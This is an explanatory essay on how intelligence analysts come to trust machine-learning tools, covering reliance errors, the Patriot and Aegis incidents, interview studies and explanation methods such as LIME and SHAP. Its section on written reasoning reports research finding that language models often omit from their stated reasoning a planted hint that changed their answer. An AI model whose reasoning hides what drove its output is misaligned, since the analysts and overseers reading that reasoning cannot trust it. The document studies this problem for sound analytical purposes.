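# Trust in machine-learning systems for intelligence and defence analysis: explanations, track record, formal approval and analyst involvement

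## Analysts, machine-learning tools and what trust means

Intelligence analysts study incomplete and often unreliable information about foreign governments, armed forces and terrorist groups, and write judgements that ministers, officials and commanders use to make decisions. More and more of that information now passes through machine-learning software before it reaches them. This software derives its rules from example data instead of following rules written by a programmer, as older programs did. It sorts and translates intercepted messages, picks out objects in satellite images and, in the last few years, drafts text. An analyst has time to check only some of what it produces. She must either trust the rest or leave it unused, and a wrong choice either way can affect a decision about a military strike or a public warning.

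### The analyst's work

In *AI and Expertise*, Martin (the pen name of a counterintelligence analyst) describes intelligence as a delegation, in which decision-makers rely on a specialised service to gather information and interpret it. A policymaker cannot sit in on another country's foreign-policy deliberations, so a case officer recruits somebody who does, and a military planner who cannot inspect an enemy's missiles in person relies on satellite photographs. Machine learning adds another layer of delegation, because the minister relies on an analyst who relies on software whose workings neither of them can fully see.

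Intelligence work is usually described as a process called the intelligence cycle. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024), a study for Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation and signals-intelligence agency, GCHQ, simplifies this to four functions. Tasking sets out what government needs to know. In collection, the agencies gather material. In analysis and assessment, "all-source" analysts combine all the available secret and public material on a question and add their professional judgement. Dissemination brings the finished product to the people who asked for it. In practice the four functions run at the same time, with constant exchange between them, and *Emergent Intelligence* (2025), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, proposes building the whole system around that overlap.

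All-source analysts are supposed to say how strong their evidence is. The Butler Review of 2004 strongly influenced the British rules on this. It found that key judgements before the Iraq war did not reflect the limits of the intelligence behind them. Analysts now use standard terms for probability and rate their own confidence. The profession therefore had methods for deciding how far to believe a source long before machine learning arrived, and one way to see the present problem is that software does not fit easily into those methods.

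*The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024), produced by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) in Washington with the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, divides analysts' daily work into triaging new information, researching and organising data, conceiving a product, drafting it, checking the tradecraft and dealing with customers. Triage means sorting a large body of material so that people look first at what is most likely to matter. Triage by hand is slow because the analyst weighs each new item against everything she already knows.

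### Where machine learning enters

Hughes and colleagues write that machine learning enters intelligence work at collection and at processing, the stage where raw material becomes assessment. The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence, But Not the System Around It*, an opinion piece from June 2026, gives American examples of both. The National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, uses software to identify speakers and to translate across more than 90 languages, so that its analysts can sort through millions of intercepts and concentrate on the relevant ones. Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017, applied computer vision (software that recognises objects in pictures) to military imagery and has since grown into a command-and-control system. According to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley*, a September 2026 report on the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer,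 the Maven Smart System combines sensor and intelligence feeds in one interface, where users identify targets, weigh responses and track the results.

The newest tools are large language models, which generate text by predicting what is likely to come next and can summarise, answer questions and draft. The CIA's OSIRIS platform uses them to condense open-source material and lets analysts ask a chatbot questions. The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, citing Politico, reports that the agency tested 300 AI projects in a year and wants assistants in every analysis platform to help draft assessments, verify findings and identify trends. The Pentagon's GenAI.mil portal offers commercial models from Google, OpenAI and xAI. ExecutiveGov's *Maj. Gen. Robert Kinney on DIA's AI Sprint, MCP Adoption* reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency is adapting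 its own chatbot, ChatDIA, to work with AI agents, which are programs that carry out a series of steps by themselves.

These developments have made some recent expert opinion out of date. Participants in SCSP's workshops in late 2023 and early 2024 agreed that language models could take over menial tasks but would not replace analysts for now. In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, disclosed what Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) calls the first intelligence report written without human involvement. He also stressed that humans would still make the important decisions.

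The software's output is a probabilistic calculation at every stage where it is used, and Hughes and colleagues warn that errors can accumulate when one model works on the output of another. Suppose a speech recogniser gets a place name wrong in a phone call. The translation keeps the wrong name, the summary leaves out the speaker's hesitation, and the analyst reads one clean English sentence. She may know that the summariser is good but not that the speech recogniser made an error two steps earlier.

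In human-machine teaming, people and software each do part of a task and adjust to each other. Decision support is software that informs a person's judgement without replacing it. Whether software counts as decision support depends on whose judgement is meant. A report that software wrote alone may still be decision support for the minister who reads it, but it has replaced the judgement of the analyst who would have written it.

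### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

People use "trust" to mean a feeling about a system, the quality of the system or the act of using it. Confusing these leads to errors in research, so they need separate names. Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a system when being wrong would cause harm. Trustworthiness is the degree to which a system deserves reliance for a given task, regardless of how anyone feels about it. Reliance is whether a person accepts, checks or sets aside an output.

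*Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021) recounts a friendly-fire incident in the Iraq war that shows how far the two can differ. On 2 April 2003 two US Navy F/A-18 jets, returning from a mission over Baghdad, approached an area where the Army had stationed batteries of the Patriot, a highly automated missile-defence system. The system misclassified the leading jet as a ballistic missile and raised an alert, and the tactical director at the battalion's command post ordered the launchers to "ready". The system was in automatic-engagement mode, so it needed no further order to fire. Seconds later it destroyed the jet and killed the pilot.

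Investigators put part of the blame on the operators' "unwarranted and uncritical trust in automation". Konaev and colleagues attribute that trust to an air-defence culture that encouraged faith in the technology, training that gave too little practice in carefully distinguishing hostile from friendly objects, and the crews' fear of a chemical attack. None of these had much to do with how well the Patriot told aircraft from missiles. The crews therefore trusted the system more than its reliability at this task justified. They also relied on it partly because it was set to automatic mode, which had committed them to act on an alert before any of them had judged this one.

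Researchers also measure trust and reliance differently, usually using questionnaires for trust and observing behaviour for reliance. Agreement alone does not prove reliance. If an analyst and a tool both conclude that a photograph shows a tank, she might have reached that conclusion without the tool. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two measures that address this problem. The switch fraction is how often people drop their first answer and adopt the advice, while weight of advice is how far they move towards the advice on a continuous scale. Neither measure shows whether people were right to rely on the advice.

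### The four outcomes of advice

That requires knowing whether the advice was correct. Advice is correct or incorrect, and a person accepts or rejects it, which gives four outcomes.

| | The person accepts it | The person rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| **The advice is right** | Correct reliance | Under-reliance |
| **The advice is wrong** | Over-reliance | Correct rejection |

Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice and under-reliance is rejecting right advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) also uses these definitions, but some experimenters count more narrowly. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), participants decide alone before they see the advice. The paper counts over-reliance only when someone who was right at first switched to wrong advice, and under-reliance, which it calls incorrect self-reliance, only when someone who was wrong at first rejected right advice. Figures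 from the two methods are not comparable because they count different cases. The narrow count isolates the tool's influence, but it leaves out people who were already wrong and received wrong advice that agreed with them. Analysts have reason to worry about that case, because confirmation bias is among the most common faults in their work.

The table has no column for checking, though checking is often sensible, because an analyst who checks an item still accepts or rejects it afterwards. Hughes and colleagues point out that manual corroboration can use up the time the tool saved.

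Calibrated trust rises and falls with how reliable the system is in the case at hand. Matching trust to the system's average reliability is not enough. Suppose a tool labels 100 images and gets 80 right. An analyst who accepts every label makes 20 errors, all from over-reliance. One who rejects every label makes 80, all from under-reliance. A third has read that the tool is right 80% of the time, so he accepts 80 labels at random. On average, he accepts 16 wrong labels and rejects 16 right ones, making 32 errors. His trust matches the tool's average performance, but he makes more errors than the analyst who accepted every label. To do better than that analyst, he needs some way to tell right labels from wrong ones.

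### Why more trust is not in itself a good result

A rise in trust can therefore be good or bad. If a redesigned screen leads analysts to accept more of the tool's labels, both correct and incorrect, under-reliance falls and over-reliance rises, but the tool itself has not changed. The redesign would still look like a success on a questionnaire about trust.

Konaev and colleagues describe an experiment that shows how readily people can accept what an automated system tells them. Experimenters put 25 pilots in a flight simulator and gave them a false automated warning of an engine fire, while the other engine readings stayed normal. All 25 shut the engine down. The pilots also missed 55 per cent of the other failures the experimenters had planted, such as wrongly loaded altitude data, and the more experienced pilots were less likely to notice them. The sample is small and analysts work in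 different conditions; a pilot who gets a fire warning has good reason to act before checking it. The result on experience is harder to dismiss, since it suggests that long use of a reliable system can itself make people less alert to its errors.

Too little trust can also do harm. People often start with high expectations of a new system and then, after an early mistake, rate it below its real reliability. For an intelligence service, this may mean that a message goes unread. Hughes and colleagues argue that, because so much material now exists, an assessment body that declines to use AI risks breaching the British standard that analysis be comprehensive.

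Whether under-reliance or over-reliance is more common depends on the setting. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams that answered questions with help from two AI systems, found under-reliance in 3.9 per cent of the cases where the AI could have helped, and over-reliance in 1.7 per cent of the cases where the humans were right at first. Both rates are low, but over-reliance rose above 10 per cent when both systems gave the same wrong answer. Assessing a foreign army is very different from answering questions, but analysts also look for corroboration, and agreement between models with overlapping training data is not independent confirmation.

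### Describing what a tool does

Four more terms recur in any discussion of these tools. Precision is the share of flagged items that are relevant. Recall is the share of relevant items that the tool flags. If 50 messages in a batch of 1,000 matter, and a triage tool flags 40 messages of which 30 matter, its precision is 75 per cent and its recall 60 per cent. The analyst sees the ten false alarms. She does not see the 20 messages it missed, which is why recall is the harder of the two to judge from the desk. (How far to believe a single flag also depends on how rare relevant messages are to begin with.)

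Practitioners at the SCSP workshops also worried about triage that screens out everything except the most relevant content. Analysts build expertise partly by reading material only loosely related to their subject, and occasionally such an item turns out to be the first sign of a new development. A tool with high precision could still make its users worse analysts over the years.

The other two terms refer to types of explanation. A local explanation gives the reasons for one output, for instance by highlighting the words that led a tool to flag a message. A global explanation describes how the system works in general.

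An analyst reviewing a flagged message might have a precision figure from last year's test, a highlighted phrase and a general account of the model. The figure describes the tool's average performance, while the highlighting concerns this one message. It is not obvious how to combine them, or whether they are enough if nobody has approved the tool for this use. The Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at the Alan Turing Institute, which also published the study by Hughes and colleagues, published a 2022 report on what must be in place before an analyst should trust such a system's output.

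## The case for treating trust as a property of the whole system

That report is *Human-Machine Teaming in Intelligence Analysis*, by Anna Knack, Richard Carter and Alexander Babuta. According to UKAuthority, a British news site on public-sector technology, they consulted stakeholders and concluded that machine learning could help analysts sift and prioritise large amounts of data. They also concluded that much depends on the analyst's expertise and the setting where she uses the output. They found that technical explanations of these systems tended to focus on the mathematics, and recommended tailoring explanations to the reader, since a data scientist, an analyst and an oversight body need different things.

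Their other recommendations went beyond the model itself. They wanted a standard vocabulary for discussing machine learning, data scientists available to analysts as a support service, tools that fit analysts' existing software and routines from the outset, and analysts involved in prototyping. They argued that adoption needs a "system-level approach" that takes account of existing policies and practices, including legal authorisations.

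The "system" here includes the software, the data, the screen, the people who label and test, the analysts who use the results and the rules they work under. Strictly speaking, trust is something a person has, so calling it a property of the system is loose wording. The claim is that whether analysts trust a model, and whether they should, depends partly on things outside the model.

### The argument step by step

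Suppose a triage tool flags an intercepted message as being about an arms shipment and highlights the word "delivery". The analyst can see from the highlighting how the flag arose, but not how often such flags are right. A tool whose flags are right 90 per cent of the time could highlight the same word as one whose flags are right 30 per cent of the time. To decide whether to rely on the flag, she also needs the error rate for messages like this one.

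An analyst can seldom measure a tool's error rate herself. Other people labelled the training examples, chose the test material and decided that the results were good enough. Her knowledge of the error rate is only as good as their work, so she has reason to ask who checked the tool, on what material and for which use.

She also has to consider what a mistake would cost. Let *p* be the probability that a flag is right, *a* the cost of acting on a wrong flag and *r* the cost of ignoring a right one. Accepting the flag has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*a*, and rejecting it has an expected cost of *pr*. Accepting is the cheaper choice when *p* is greater than *a*/(*a* + *r*). If the two mistakes cost the same, the threshold is one half. If acting on a wrong flag costs 19 times as much as ignoring a right one, the threshold is 0.95. A tool that is right 80 per cent of the time clears the lower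 bar and fails the higher one, although its explanation is the same in both cases. (The analyst can also check the flag, which is often the best choice when the threshold is high.)

Requirements for trust therefore have to cover the error rate, the quality of the checking and the stakes, as well as whether the tool explains its outputs.

The argument shows that an explanation is not enough on its own, but it does not show that explanations matter little. If the highlighted word "delivery" refers to the birth of a baby, the analyst can see at once that the flag is wrong, however accurate the tool is on average. The argument also leaves open how much weight each factor should get.

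Experts in other fields have reached similar conclusions. *Trust Me?* (McGarry, 2021) reports on a workshop where 22 people, most of them from universities, discussed autonomous systems such as drones and online recommendation services. One participant described trust as "the other side of the coin of risk", and McGarry concluded from the discussion that trust is a "distributed concern", spread over users, developers, regulators and others. However, the organisers had asked participants to map the parties involved in each system, which made such a conclusion likely.

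### Performance, process and purpose

Research on automation had distinguished several grounds for trust long before today's tools existed. *Trust in Automation*, a 2004 article by John Lee and Katrina See, is the standard reference. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach her goals when the situation is uncertain and she is vulnerable, and it gives trust three bases. Performance is what the automation does, including how reliably it has done it. Process is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether people now use it for that.

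Explanations mostly cover a system's process, its track record covers its performance, and formal approval can cover its purpose if it names the approved uses. An analyst can know about any one of these without knowing about the others. She might know that a translation tool gets nine sentences in ten right but not how it works, or understand its method well but not know that its developers meant it for news broadcasts rather than telephone calls.

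In *Trustable AI*, a 2021 article on naval intelligence, Dorton and Harper describe an incident in which a junior watchstander misunderstood the purpose of a software system's labels. An aircraft carrier was off the coast of Virginia, preparing for deployment. While the watch supervisor was briefly away, the watchstander reported a dangerous aerial threat to the tactical action officer, who nearly sent the ship to general quarters before realising that the threat could not be there, given the range and the operating area. The watchstander did not know that the software labelled each radar track as the most dangerous thing it could not rule out.

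That setting is defensible on a warship, where missing an attack is far worse than a false alarm. But the label meant "worst case not yet excluded", and the watchstander read it as an identification. Dorton and Harper blame the lack of an explanation. A line of text on the screen might well have prevented the mistake, and better training might have too. This fault in how people and software worked together damaged trust between people. The officer stopped trusting the watchstander, the supervisor and their whole section, and the watchstander needed nearly half the deployment to win that trust back.

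### What intelligence professionals report

The carrier story comes from interviews in which the two researchers used the critical incident technique, a method from the 1950s for learning from particular events. They asked each participant to name an AI tool from their intelligence work and describe an event that had made them gain or lose trust in it. The researchers then recorded which trust factors from a list appeared in each story.

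Nine of the early stories came from naval intelligence, four about gaining trust and five about losing it.

| Factor | Stories of gained trust (4) | Stories of lost trust (5) |
|---|---|---|
| Explainability | 3 | 5 |
| Usefulness for the task | 3 | 3 |
| Reputation among colleagues | 2 | 0 |
| Errors and false alarms | 0 | 3 |
| Predictability | 0 | 0 |

The full study, *A Naturalistic Investigation of Trust, AI, and Intelligence Work* (Dorton and Harper, 2022), covered 30 incidents from 29 people across the American armed forces and intelligence agencies. It reports that explainability and performance were the most prominent factors and that most incidents involved two or more factors.

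Explainability came at or near the top both times, which makes it harder to play explanations down. This is still consistent with the claim that explanations are one factor among several. The counts record only whether a factor was present in a story, not how much it mattered.

Participants used "explainability" to mean any understanding of what a tool was doing, why and how, even if that understanding didn't come from a screen. One collector of signals intelligence knew his system's methods well enough to see that it was good at pointing out things a person might miss but poor at classifying them, so he used it only to point things out. In another account, search-and-rescue planners received a flawed mapping product and could not find the errors because they did not understand the theory behind it. In both cases, understanding the tool mattered because it would show people where the tool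 was likely to fail, which is information about performance on a particular task.

Reputation led one analyst to trust a tool "a bit before even using it", because the team he was joining already used it and he trusted the team. His trust was not based on any knowledge of the tool, so whether it was justified depends on how the team came to use it, which he may not have known.

### How other people change a user's trust

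Most research treats trust as a relation between a user and a machine, with the surroundings as background. Dorton (2022), in *Supradyadic Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, re-examined the same 30 incidents for cases that did not fit this view. He uses "supradyadic" to describe trust that depends on what people outside the user-machine pair do with the tool, not only on endorsement or reputation. These people build the tool, feed it data, work alongside it or use its results.

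He found 27 such interactions. Seventeen took place before the participant used the tool. In ten of these, trust depended on whether end users or subject experts had helped to develop the tool, and in the other seven it depended on how people had labelled or entered the tool's data. One participant lost trust after learning that the analysts who labelled the training data could not record how confident they were or answer "I don't know". They had to choose a label even when they were unsure, so the tool was trained on their guesses as if they were facts.

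In four of the seven interactions that took place during use, people who were not using the tool confirmed or disputed its output. Trust rose when another intelligence cell independently found the same threat as the software. (Hughes and colleagues later found that senior British officials were also more willing to trust AI-derived intelligence when other sources supported it.) Two participants lost trust because their colleagues had come to depend on a tool and no longer knew the subject well enough to notice its errors. Another participant gained trust because he could shout across the hallway to somebody who would fix the tool.

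The remaining three came after a tool had been used. In one, the tool quickly produced a number, but the analysts needed a month or more to find the actual answer. By then more senior people had settled on the tool's figure, and the analysts had to tell them to go back to their bosses and admit it was wrong. A better model would have helped, but so would a rule about when to share preliminary figures outside the office.

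In the usual model, a user's trust in a tool is T = f(v₁, …, vₘ), where each *v* is the level of one factor, such as the tool's reliability. Dorton's version is T = f(v₁, …, vₘ, h₁, …, hₙ), where each *h* stands for one way other people interact with the tool. He does not specify the function or how much weight the new terms have, so the formula cannot yet predict anything. He calls it a "folk theory" and says it is probably a gross oversimplification.

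He also concedes that badly labelled data may simply be a sign of poor performance, which the two-party model already covers. This is a fair point, and it could also apply to some of the ten cases about development, since a participant may expect a tool to work badly if nobody who does the job helped to design it. It applies least to cases where the tool's accuracy stays the same but colleagues lose their skills or managers misuse a result. The distinction matters less to someone writing requirements than to a theorist, because poor labelling makes a tool less trustworthy whichever model of trust is right, and an analyst cannot see the poor labelling in the output.

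Dorton later broadened the idea. *Systemic Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which he wrote with colleagues, argues that researchers often examine trust too narrowly and should study it where people work. CREST's *Understanding the problem of explanation when using AI in intelligence analysis* likewise assumes that cooperation between a person and a machine is one interaction among many.

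### Patriot and Aegis

If trust depends on the whole system, two organisations with similar machines should trust them differently when they train and organise their people differently. The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis air-defence systems allow a rough test of this. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares the two.

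The two work in very similar ways. Both track aircraft and missiles by radar and can identify them from their position, speed, electronic emissions and response to an automatic "friend or foe" query. Both can leave the decision to fire to a person, or fire automatically at anything that meets set conditions unless a person stops them.

The Army and the Navy use Patriot and Aegis differently. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the Patriot's default, on the grounds that an incoming ballistic missile leaves very little time. Critics said that Patriot training relied on "rote drills". The Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War added to confidence in the system. In the Navy, several qualified officers and sailors take part in identifying a radar track, and they can do this by hand even when Aegis is in an autonomous mode. A Navy training manual also warns that the friend-or-foe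 equipment may be malfunctioning.

In 2003, Patriot batteries were involved in three friendly-fire incidents in Iraq, including the shooting down of the Navy jet described earlier. In some of these, the system was in semi-automatic mode, and a person confirmed the attack on a wrongly identified track even though the crew had the authority to refuse. Kahn and colleagues take this as evidence that the Army had taught its crews to trust the machine regardless of its mode.

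A disaster also happened under the Navy's approach. In July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner, killing nearly 300 people. Aegis had worked correctly. Its data showed a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending. They were fighting Iranian vessels at the time, had been warned of an attack that weekend, and knew that an Iraqi jet had struck another American ship, the USS Stark, the year before. They made the opposite error to the Patriot crews, who accepted wrong information from their system. Teaching people to put their own judgement first does not by itself make them better at recognising when the machine is right.

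The comparison rests on only a handful of accidents, and part of the evidence for the Navy's scepticism is a manual from 1991, three years after the airliner was shot down. Sailors following that manual would assume an aircraft was an enemy if it gave no correct friend-or-foe response and time was short, so doubting a sensor does not always mean being slow to fire.

The crews' trust also came partly from an earlier war, and they did not allow for the different conditions in 2003. According to a Pentagon review cited in Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, Patriot batteries might have had to counter nine ballistic missile attacks in the first 30 days of the 2003 war, while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. Even one misidentification per thousand sorties would have produced 41 false targets, compared with nine real attacks.

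*Machine Failing* (2024) instead traces military accidents, including the Vincennes and the 2003 Patriot shootings, to how the armed forces buy and develop software. It also cites an earlier Patriot failure, in which the computer lost precision in tracking incoming missiles after running continuously for a long time. Specialists knew of the fault and had written a patch, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long. Changing the Army's culture would not have fixed that fault. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), an advocacy paper, likewise treats brittleness and opacity as design problems rather than operators' problems.

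This is evidence against blaming the crews' training alone, but not against the broader claim, since developers and buyers are part of the system too. However, if every possible cause belongs to "the system", no accident could contradict the claim, and it would be of little use to someone deciding what to require. To be useful, it has to make a testable prediction, for example that changing the training or staffing will change what people do with the same software. The comparison of Patriot and Aegis gives that prediction some support, though nobody varied the training while holding everything else constant.

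### Trust in a bad system

Reputation, approval and a good record can all make people trust a system that does not deserve it. A poor system with a respected sponsor would have all three. Kahn and colleagues cite the British Post Office, where faulty accounting software (not AI) led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters. The software was so well regarded inside the organisation that people found it easier to believe that hundreds of sub-postmasters were thieves than that the computer was wrong, despite substantial evidence of an error.

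Small things such as the interface can also affect trust. MITRE (2024), an American non-profit that does research for the government, quotes an intelligence user who said that what would make him trust a tool more was "not even the algorithm, but the user interface", which should look sleek and organised. A good interface does reduce some errors, but it doesn't fix those a model has learned from bad labels.

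The objection is right about how people come to trust a system, and it is a good reason not to write requirements that aim at trust itself. It is weaker against the argument about what justifies trust. A cue helps justify trust if it would have been different had the system been worse. A colleague's recommendation meets this standard if she compared the tool's output with what later turned out to be true, but not if she only liked using it. Approval meets it if the approving body tested the tool for this use and could have rejected it. By this standard, the Patriot's success in 1991 was real evidence about how it would perform in that kind of war, but poor evidence about how it would perform in a different kind.

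Explanations need the same treatment because a persuasive explanation of a wrong answer can also create unwarranted trust. Relying on explanations alone would therefore not remove the problem.

### What people say and what they do

Dorton and Harper's evidence consists of stories that people told about themselves, sometimes years later. People don't always know why they trusted something. "I understood how it worked" is also a more respectable reason than "everyone else was using it", so more people may have cited explainability than were actually swayed by it. Participants also had to describe a defining event. An analyst who has accepted a tool's output every day for two years without thinking about it has no such event to describe, yet her reliance may most need examining.

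The evidence on formal approval has the same weakness. Dorton and Harper list eleven trust factors in the naval article, and approval is not among them. An analyst on a classified network can presumably seldom use unapproved software, so approval rarely changes in her work and would rarely appear in a story. These interviews therefore provide very little evidence about whether approval affects trust. The case for including it rests mainly on the reasoning about second-hand knowledge and on the demand for assurance that Hughes and colleagues found among senior officials.

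Still, some of the stories describe behaviour. The signals collector changed his workflow, and another user, whom MITRE quotes, used the tool less because combing through reports for relevant information took hours a day. The accident records also show behaviour, but only in cases that ended badly. Laboratory experiments observe behaviour directly, but usually with simpler tasks and less at stake. *What’s Informing Trust and Adoption?* (2026) questions whether the rationalistic approaches that defence bodies often use suit the adoption of AI, and favours studying it in the workplace. None of these studies had the most useful evidence, which would be logs of what analysts accept, check and reject before and after a change in one factor, such as a new approval, while the model stays the same.

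### New cases

Intelligence services care a great deal about things that have not happened before. Suppose an image classifier has a good record on known types of armoured vehicle, and an accredited body has approved it for them. If it then labels a vehicle of a type nobody has seen, neither the record nor the approval covers the case. The analyst has the image, her own knowledge and whatever the tool can show her about how it reached the label, so an explanation may be worth more than everything else.

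*Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI* (Tomsett, Preece and colleagues, 2020) addresses a related problem in military coalitions, where users need to adjust their trust in a system quickly. Its approach relies on systems that people can interpret and that also indicate how uncertain they are. The indication of uncertainty is important because a new case may be far outside the model's training data. An explanation that highlights the turret and the track width shows the analyst which features the model used, but not whether those features still distinguish one vehicle from another when the design is new to the model.

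She has to judge that for herself, and she can do so only if she knows armoured vehicles and has the time. This is the expertise that some participants worried their colleagues were losing. The Patriot crews of 2003 also faced unfamiliar conditions, but they had only seconds to decide and could hardly have studied an explanation, whereas an analyst with an afternoon could. She also has to realise that the case is new, and the track record and formal approval can help her do so if somebody wrote down which vehicles the testers used.

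## What explanations do and do not give an analyst

"Explanation" can mean several different things. A triage tool might highlight words in a message, show similar past messages or print a confidence score, while a language model might cite documents or write out its reasoning. The analyst learns something different from each, but none directly establishes whether the output is right.

### Highlighted features

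Feature attribution assigns each part of an input a score for how much it contributed to the output. Software usually displays these scores as highlighted words or a heatmap over an image.

The LIME method (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations) does this without access to the model's inner workings. It makes many altered copies of one input, for example by deleting words from a message, and records how the model scores each copy. It then fits a weighted sum to those scores, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily. The weights show which words pushed the score up or down for that message.

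*A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) repeats a well-known example, in which a classifier sorted newsgroup posts into "Christian" and "Atheism" and got 92.4 per cent of its test posts right. The explanation method LIME showed that the classifier relied on a quirk of the dataset, without which it could not have told the two apart. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), which introduced LIME, cites the headers in this collection as features that users would not want to trust. Accuracy on the test posts could not reveal the fault, because those posts had the same quirk. Similarly, an image classifier that recognised missile launchers by the desert behind them could pass its test, but a heatmap concentrated on the sand would expose the fault.

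The LIME paper also tested whether such explanations help users decide whether to trust single predictions. The researchers marked a random quarter of the features as untrustworthy, and counted a prediction as untrustworthy if removing those features changed it. Simulated users with LIME's explanations made these decisions with high precision and high recall, while the rival methods fell short on one or the other. But the researchers assumed that the simulated users could recognise every untrustworthy feature. A real analyst may not know that a header or a patch of sand is a bad reason for a prediction.

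### A worked example of SHAP

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed another attribution method, SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). It uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. SHAP treats the features as the players and the model's score as the payout.

A tool might score messages between 0 and 1 for how likely they are to concern an arms shipment. Feature A is the word "delivery" and feature B is the name of a port. The score is 0.1 with neither feature, 0.3 with A alone, 0.2 with B alone and 0.7 with both. A raises the score by 0.2 if it is added before B and by 0.5 if it is added after B, so the method averages A's contribution over both orders.

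| Order of arrival | Credit to A | Credit to B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 | 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 |
| B, then A | 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5 | 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.25 |

The two credits add up to 0.6, the gap between the score with both features and the score with neither. In practice, SHAP usually measures the gap from the model's average prediction. *Generating Counterfactual and Contrastive Explanations using SHAP* (2019) points out that LIME does not guarantee that its weights add up in this way. Lundberg and Lee proved that, among explanations that work by adding up credits, only one has a certain set of desirable properties.

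The credits fully account for the score but don't show that it is right, because the arithmetic only divides up whatever score the model produced. If the sender was only expecting a parcel from Rotterdam, the score should have been close to zero, yet every number in the table would be the same. The table also wouldn't show whether the model had learned from badly labelled messages.

Models that behave differently can also produce the same credits. Another model might score 0.1 with neither feature, 0.45 with A alone, 0.35 with B alone and 0.7 with both. Its credits would also be 0.35 and 0.25. But if the port's name turned out to be a transcription error, the first model's score would fall to 0.3 and the second's only to 0.45. An analyst therefore can't tell from the highlighting whether the flag would survive the loss of one clue.

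Real messages have far more than two features. Even 20 features give more than a million combinations to score, and *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that SHAP's general-purpose version therefore uses approximations that assume independent features and a linear model. Words in a message are rarely independent, and a linear model could not have produced the example above, where the two clues together add twice what they add separately. The highlighting on an analyst's screen may therefore be an estimate of the credits, and few screens are likely to show how accurate it is.

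### Examples, confidence scores and citations

Explanation by example shows the analyst past cases that the system treats as similar. She can then judge whether the resemblance is real, much as analysts already compare a new photograph with old ones. However, the examples don't show which resemblance the model used.

A confidence score is a model's estimate of how likely its output is to be right. It is not strictly an explanation, because it gives no reason for the output, but the two compete for space on the screen, and explanations are often no more helpful. The score is useful only if somebody has checked it against results. Outputs marked 80 per cent should be right about 80 per cent of the time, but neural networks' scores are often inaccurate until developers correct them using separate data.

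Citations may be the most familiar aid a language model can offer, since analysts footnote their own work. A citation lets the analyst open the document and check whether it supports the sentence. It doesn't show what the model left out, and five citations to reports that all repeat one original source amount to a single source. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 308 people answered questions with a model's help. Written explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, both correct and incorrect. People relied less on incorrect answers when the model supplied sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

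### Whether written reasoning is faithful

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. To an analyst this looks like a colleague's working notes, and she can check each step for errors of fact or logic. These checks don't show whether the written steps are the ones that produced the answer. Researchers call an account "faithful" if it reflects how the model reached its output.

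Researchers can plant a hint to test whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. Where the hint changed a model's choice, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did so in 25 per cent of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1's in 39 per cent. Developers have since replaced both models, so these percentages are a poor guide to current ones, and answering an exam question with a planted hint is very different from assessing a foreign army. The finding still matters for intelligence work, because the wording of the tasking or a minister's known view might act as a hint, and an analyst reading sensible reasoning could not tell that the model had relied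 on it.

A model's written reasoning can help an analyst find mistakes even if it is unfaithful, meaning that it does not reflect how the model reached its answer. For example, if the model writes that a convoy left on Tuesday and a satellite image shows the convoy in its depot on Wednesday, the analyst has found a mistake. Finding no mistake is weaker evidence that the model reasoned well than finding one is that the model got something wrong.

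### The CREST framework

All of these methods start from what the software can produce. The Centre for Research and Evidence on Security Threats (CREST), which Britain's security and intelligence agencies help to fund, started instead from how people explain things to each other. In its report on explanation in intelligence analysis, Baber, McCormick and Apperley (2021) treat explanation as the process by which two parties establish and maintain common ground. The two parties have to agree on which features of a situation to attend to and why those features are relevant.

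The framework has three levels of relevance. A "cluster" is a set of features that typically occur together. A "belief" gives a reason why they do, and a "policy" justifies the belief and connects it to action. For example, the cluster might be a port, a container number and a mention of tractor parts, which tend to appear together in flagged messages. The belief might be that a smuggling network describes weapons as farm machinery, and the policy might be to pass any such message to the maritime team within the hour.

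At best, LIME and SHAP can identify the cluster of features, such as the port and the tractor parts, but neither represents the concept of smuggling. CREST's *AI and senior managers* warns that people fill this gap with "their own beliefs, hunches, and expectations". CREST's *AI and system developers* adds that people are very good at inventing a reason for any combination of features, particularly one that fits a story they already favour. An analyst who suspects smuggling will see it in the highlighted words, and she may then count the tool's flag as independent support for her theory.

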